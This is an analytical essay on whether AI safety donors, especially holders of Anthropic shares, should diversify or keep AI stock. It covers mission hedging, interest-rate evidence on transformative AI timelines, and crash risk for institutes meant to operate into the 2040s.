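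Anthropic's wealth could be spread across many donors, which would make an institute less dependent on any one of them. If half of Anthropic's employees give through their own accounts, an institute that offends one can approach more than 2,600 others. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But these donors have the same employer, own the same shares and may ask the same advisers where to give. They could all dislike the same proposal without coordinating, and a fall in the share price would reduce their wealth at the same time.

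Donors can separate their giving from their financial interests to some extent. A spokesperson for Tuna and Moskovitz said they had moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no votes, and that employees receive special votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Pledging therefore gives employees influence inside the company, which could help those who want it to be more careful. None of these arrangements makes the grantee independent of the donor.

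Institutes can protect themselves better by limiting how much they take from any one source. If 60% of an institute's budget comes from people with Anthropic shares, a 70% fall in those donations would cut the budget by 42%. If the institute limits their share to 20%, the cut would be 14%, and it could survive losing those donors if it published something they disliked. The older foundations behind Humanity AI could supply some of the rest, since their fortunes predate today's AI companies. An institute that hopes to be working in 2046 could also ask donors for an irrevocable endowment, which would let it criticise whichever companies are leading by then.

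## Whether charitable money should stay in AI shares

An endowment of AI shares can lose most of its value long before 2046. The donor or the institute can sell the shares and buy something safer, and a foundation or donor-advised fund can usually do this without paying capital gains tax. The main argument for keeping the shares is mission hedging, or holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse or more urgent.

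### How mission hedging works

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran gave the strategy its name. An anti-smoking foundation, for example, might buy tobacco shares. If tobacco companies do well, there are more smokers to help and the foundation has more money to help them. If the companies fail, the foundation loses money, but it also needs less because fewer people smoke.

Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, works out when this makes sense. A foundation invests its money, then learns both how bad the problem has become and what its investments have earned, and then spends everything on the problem. For each dollar it moves from asset k to asset j, the gain is roughly

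Cov(u, r_j − r_k) + E(u) × E(r_j − r_k)

Here u is the good that one more dollar would do, r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term, the covariance Cov, is positive if asset j tends to do better than asset k when money is more useful. The second term is the ordinary financial gain or loss from the switch. A foundation that looks only at returns ignores the first term, and one that refuses to own tobacco shares deliberately gives it up.

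Hedging therefore works only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. The harm may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the work may have a proportional effect. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other donors and causes, including AI. In his climate example, a $1 million endowment invested in oil companies earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while an ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 in both cases. He supposes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. If the two cases are equally likely, the oil shares earn $15,000 less on average, but the money they earn buys an average of 3,050 years of healthy life instead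 of 2,750.

He also noted that hedging could fail, because a problem may become so bad that money can no longer do much about it, even while the harmful companies are still making profits. He thought hedging suited AI best if the technology advanced slowly enough for donors to spend their gains.

### An example with two arrival dates

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and a dollar does ten times as much good if it arrives early. AI shares return 2.5 times the amount invested in the early case and 0.5 times in the late case. A broad index fund returns 1.5 times in both. The table shows the result of investing $1 in each, where one unit of good is what a dollar does in the late case.

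| Investment | Money if early | Money if late | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in AI shares | $2.50 | $0.50 | 12.75 |
| Half in each | $2.00 | $1.00 | 10.5 |
| All in the index | $1.50 | $1.50 | 8.25 |

AI shares and the index have the same average return, so the whole 4.5-unit difference in expected good comes from Roth Tran's covariance term. AI shares do more expected good because they pay out more when money is most useful. But if transformative AI arrives late, they leave a third as much money as the index does.

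A donor saving for work in the late case, such as keeping a small regulator independent in the 2040s, should compare $0.50 with $1.50 and buy the index. She can do this even if she thinks early arrival matters more overall, as long as others are preparing for it.

The example also depends on money being more useful in the early case, which may not be true for large funders, as MacAskill and Taylor argue. If a dollar did half as much good in the early case as in the late one, AI shares would score 0.875 and the index 1.125.

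The calculation so far assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Suppose instead that each doubling of the field's money adds the same amount of good, and that this amount is twice as large in the early case. The best split for the field is then half AI shares and half index. If the field already had three quarters of its money in AI shares, a small donor should put everything in the index, because the field as a whole would be hedging too much. AI governance may well be in this position, because much of its future funding could come from people with shares in Anthropic.

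### Dickens's comparison

Michael Dickens made a more realistic comparison in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data up to 2022. He imagines donors who have half their money in a legacy holding, such as shares in a company one of them founded, and half in the diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk. They sell a little of the legacy holding, and Dickens asks whether the proceeds would do more expected good in the diversified portfolio, with borrowed money added to raise the return, or in a hedge such as a basket of AI shares.

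Whether charitable money should stay in AI shares depends on how much more useful money becomes when AI advances faster, how much the speed of AI progress varies, and how closely the shares' returns track that speed.

He mostly assumes that the usefulness of money rises in proportion to AI progress, a relationship he admits he "basically made up". If transformative AI is far off, somebody else will probably have any given research idea later anyway, so paying for it now achieves less. To estimate how much AI progress varies, he looked at industry revenues, AI benchmark scores and changes in forecasts, and got yearly figures between 4% and 20%.

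Good hedges were hard to find. On a scale where 1 means two things always move together, the average correlation between an industry's share prices and its revenue was only 0.21. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, barely better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens thought 0.5 was about the highest achievable correlation. The next table shows the correlation a hedge needed to beat a worldwide portfolio of shares and bonds.

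| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Hedging did worse when compared with a portfolio that Dickens expected to earn more than the worldwide one, and it lost to that portfolio even with optimistic inputs. It also lost in a version where the donors' wealth simply grows until AGI arrives.

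Hedging usually does worse than investing in a diversified worldwide portfolio, which is much less volatile, so donors can borrow to buy more of it. Dickens assumes that the portfolio returns 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, while the hedge returns 7% with a volatility of 25%. If donors borrow at 2% and hold 2.8 times as much of the portfolio, they take about the same risk as with the hedge and can expect about 10% a year. The hedge would have to return about 3 percentage points more than usual to match that.

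Donors who can't or won't borrow don't get this advantage, and Dickens thinks they should probably hedge. The advantage also depends on cheap loans. If borrowing cost 4%, the same strategy would return about 6.8%, slightly less than the hedge, unless the portfolio's expected return also rose.

Other parts of the analysis are out of date. In 2022, companies such as Google did most of the leading AI research but earned their money from other things. Investors can now buy Anthropic shares, whose price should follow AI progress more closely, but it will take years of trading to measure the correlation.

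Anthropic's employees already have an enormous hedge, because their legacy holding consists of the same shares they would hedge with. Dickens found that even a small hedge usually does less good than diversifying, which is a stronger argument for them to sell some of their shares than for an ordinary donor to avoid AI shares altogether. However, he was only 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't hedge, and gave a 20% chance that he had missed something critical.

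### Do investors underestimate AI?

Dickens thinks the best argument for AI shares may be that they could beat the market if investors underestimate how fast AI will improve. This argument doesn't depend on hedging. In one of his less favourable cases for the hedge, an extra return of 1 percentage point a year was enough to make the hedge better than the worldwide portfolio.

Interest rates might show what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would save less, whether they were hopeful or afraid. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory,

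real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2 and investors raise their forecast of growth from 2% to 5% a year, the real interest rate should rise by 6 percentage points.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. The first possibility supports planning for late arrival, while the second would let donors who expect early arrival profit from the mistake. They developed the theory in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). A later version finds that real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025),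 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

The market's reaction to new AI models is harder to explain. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine American government bonds around 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Under the simple theory, good news about AI progress should have raised yields.

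Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release lowered investors' forecasts of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made them think an extreme outcome such as extinction less likely. Neither seems a natural response to a better AI model. Another possible explanation is that the gains from AI will go mainly to shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Rich shareholders might also save much of their gains, or investors might expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right.

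By the second half of 2026, economists had not settled how AI would affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers were still debating the question. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 that transformative AI is far off and that AI shares are underpriced.

Company spending suggests that some investors already expect a great deal from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. A donor who buys their shares because AI will be important is making a bet that their managers have already made. The shares will beat the market only if AI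 does better than other investors expect, and it could easily fall short if it arrives late.

### What a long wait could do to AI shares

In Forethought's comparison of early and late arrival of transformative AI, MacAskill and Taylor think that shares in today's leading AI companies are worth most if AI research is automated soon, before a slump or a rival can reduce their value. An index fund is less vulnerable to rivals because it buys new leaders as they grow, provided they are listed in the markets it covers.

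Moving money into an S&P 500 index fund still leaves donors with considerable exposure to AI. By one count from around 2024, seven large technology companies made up about 30% of the index. If those seven lost 70% of their value and nothing else changed, the index would fall by about 21%. Donors who want less exposure can buy funds that hold equal amounts of every company, funds of smaller companies, or funds of shares from outside the United States.

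Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that AI shares could crash even if the technology kept improving. Slow adoption by customers might disappoint investors, or a recession might make them avoid risk. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost about 60% of its value in 2022. Todd calculated from the price of options on its shares that it had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. A reader who used another measure from the options market got about 5%.

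Even the lower figure is worrying over a long wait. If the yearly chance stayed the same and each year were independent, the chance of at least one such year in the next twenty would be 64% at 5% a year and 96% at 15%. A basket of AI shares would be less volatile than Nvidia alone, and prices can recover, as Nvidia's did after 2022. But a fund that has to keep paying for work can't wait for a recovery before it sells. Suppose a $100 million fund spends $5 million a year, and its shares fall by 70% and stay there for three years before recovering completely. The fund has to sell half its shares at the low price to keep up its grants. It ends up with $50 million, compared with $85 million if the price had stayed the same.

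Todd expected other trouble to follow a crash. Many AI safety donors would become poorer at the same time, probably while other shares were falling too. People who had warned about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and legislators would feel less urgency. But he thought a crash would probably also mean slower AI progress and more time to prepare. A mission hedge is supposed to work this way, providing less money when the problem is less urgent.

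The consolation is weaker for governance work on a long timeline. An AI office or monitoring group still has to survive the years when the public has lost interest, and it would lose its donors' money and its political support at the same time. A dollar might then do more good than during the boom, when many others were giving. In that case AI shares add to the risk, because they lose value just when the work most needs money. A fund meant to support institutions until transformative AI arrives, if it arrives late, should hold assets that don't depend on AI's success, including enough cash or bonds to pay for several years of grants.

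### Profiting from AI companies

Some people object to donors holding AI shares at all. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, and his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest wouldn't stop them. He can also give more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is more needed if AI progresses faster. This is the argument for mission hedging.

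Tallinn concedes that the policy would work badly if transformative AI arrived very soon, because he couldn't easily sell his shares in private companies. He also worried about signalling approval of Anthropic. Another person who could have invested in the company declined partly for that reason, and partly because owning shares might bias his thinking.

Critics who want donors to divest, or sell their shares on principle, give this bias more weight. One compared AI safety donors who own AI shares with climate donors who own oil shares. Donors who own AI shares might oppose a pause in AI development, or put off selling in the hope of another large gain. Putting the shares in a donor-advised fund prevents personal profit, but the donor may still want the fund to grow so that she can give away more. The gains would also be worthless if AI killed everyone.

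Todd shares the concern about bias but thinks divesting could be very costly. If transformative AI raised AI companies from 5% to 50% of the stock market's value, their shares would do ten times as well as the index. Donors who had sold would miss most of that gain, possibly when they needed the money most. This argument is strong for donors preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, but weak for money set aside in case it arrives late.

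Divestment might also be right if owning shares helped AI companies grow faster. How much it helps depends on who receives the money. A young company that sells new shares can spend the money on chips and staff. But when someone buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only if the purchase raises the share price and makes it cheaper to raise money later.

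Roth Tran's review of research up to 2016 found little evidence that ordinary trades affect companies much. In one model, investors who refused to own polluting firms would have to hold at least 20% of the market's money before a firm cleaned up its production. Studies of the campaign to divest from companies in apartheid South Africa had mixed results, and one found that only the first of several pension fund announcements significantly lowered share prices. Even when prices change, most evidence suggests a limited effect on how much companies invest. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) likewise reports little evidence that trades by individual foundations affect companies' finances.

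AI companies may be more sensitive to their share price than oil or tobacco companies, because they need so much outside money. One study in Roth Tran's review found that firms which depend on selling new shares respond more strongly to changes in their share price. Still, a donor with $1 million in Anthropic shares owns less than a millionth of the company, and selling them would have almost no effect on how fast it builds new models. The largest holders have more reason to worry, because if Anthropic's founders and staff quickly sold all the shares they have pledged, the price could fall, which would also leave less money for charity.

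The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to sell than any effect selling would have on the company, especially for donors who fund governance work. A donor could keep some AI shares to pay for urgent work if transformative AI comes early, and gradually sell the rest to endow institutes that may still be needed in 2046. The institutes' income would no longer depend on the success of companies they may have to criticise.
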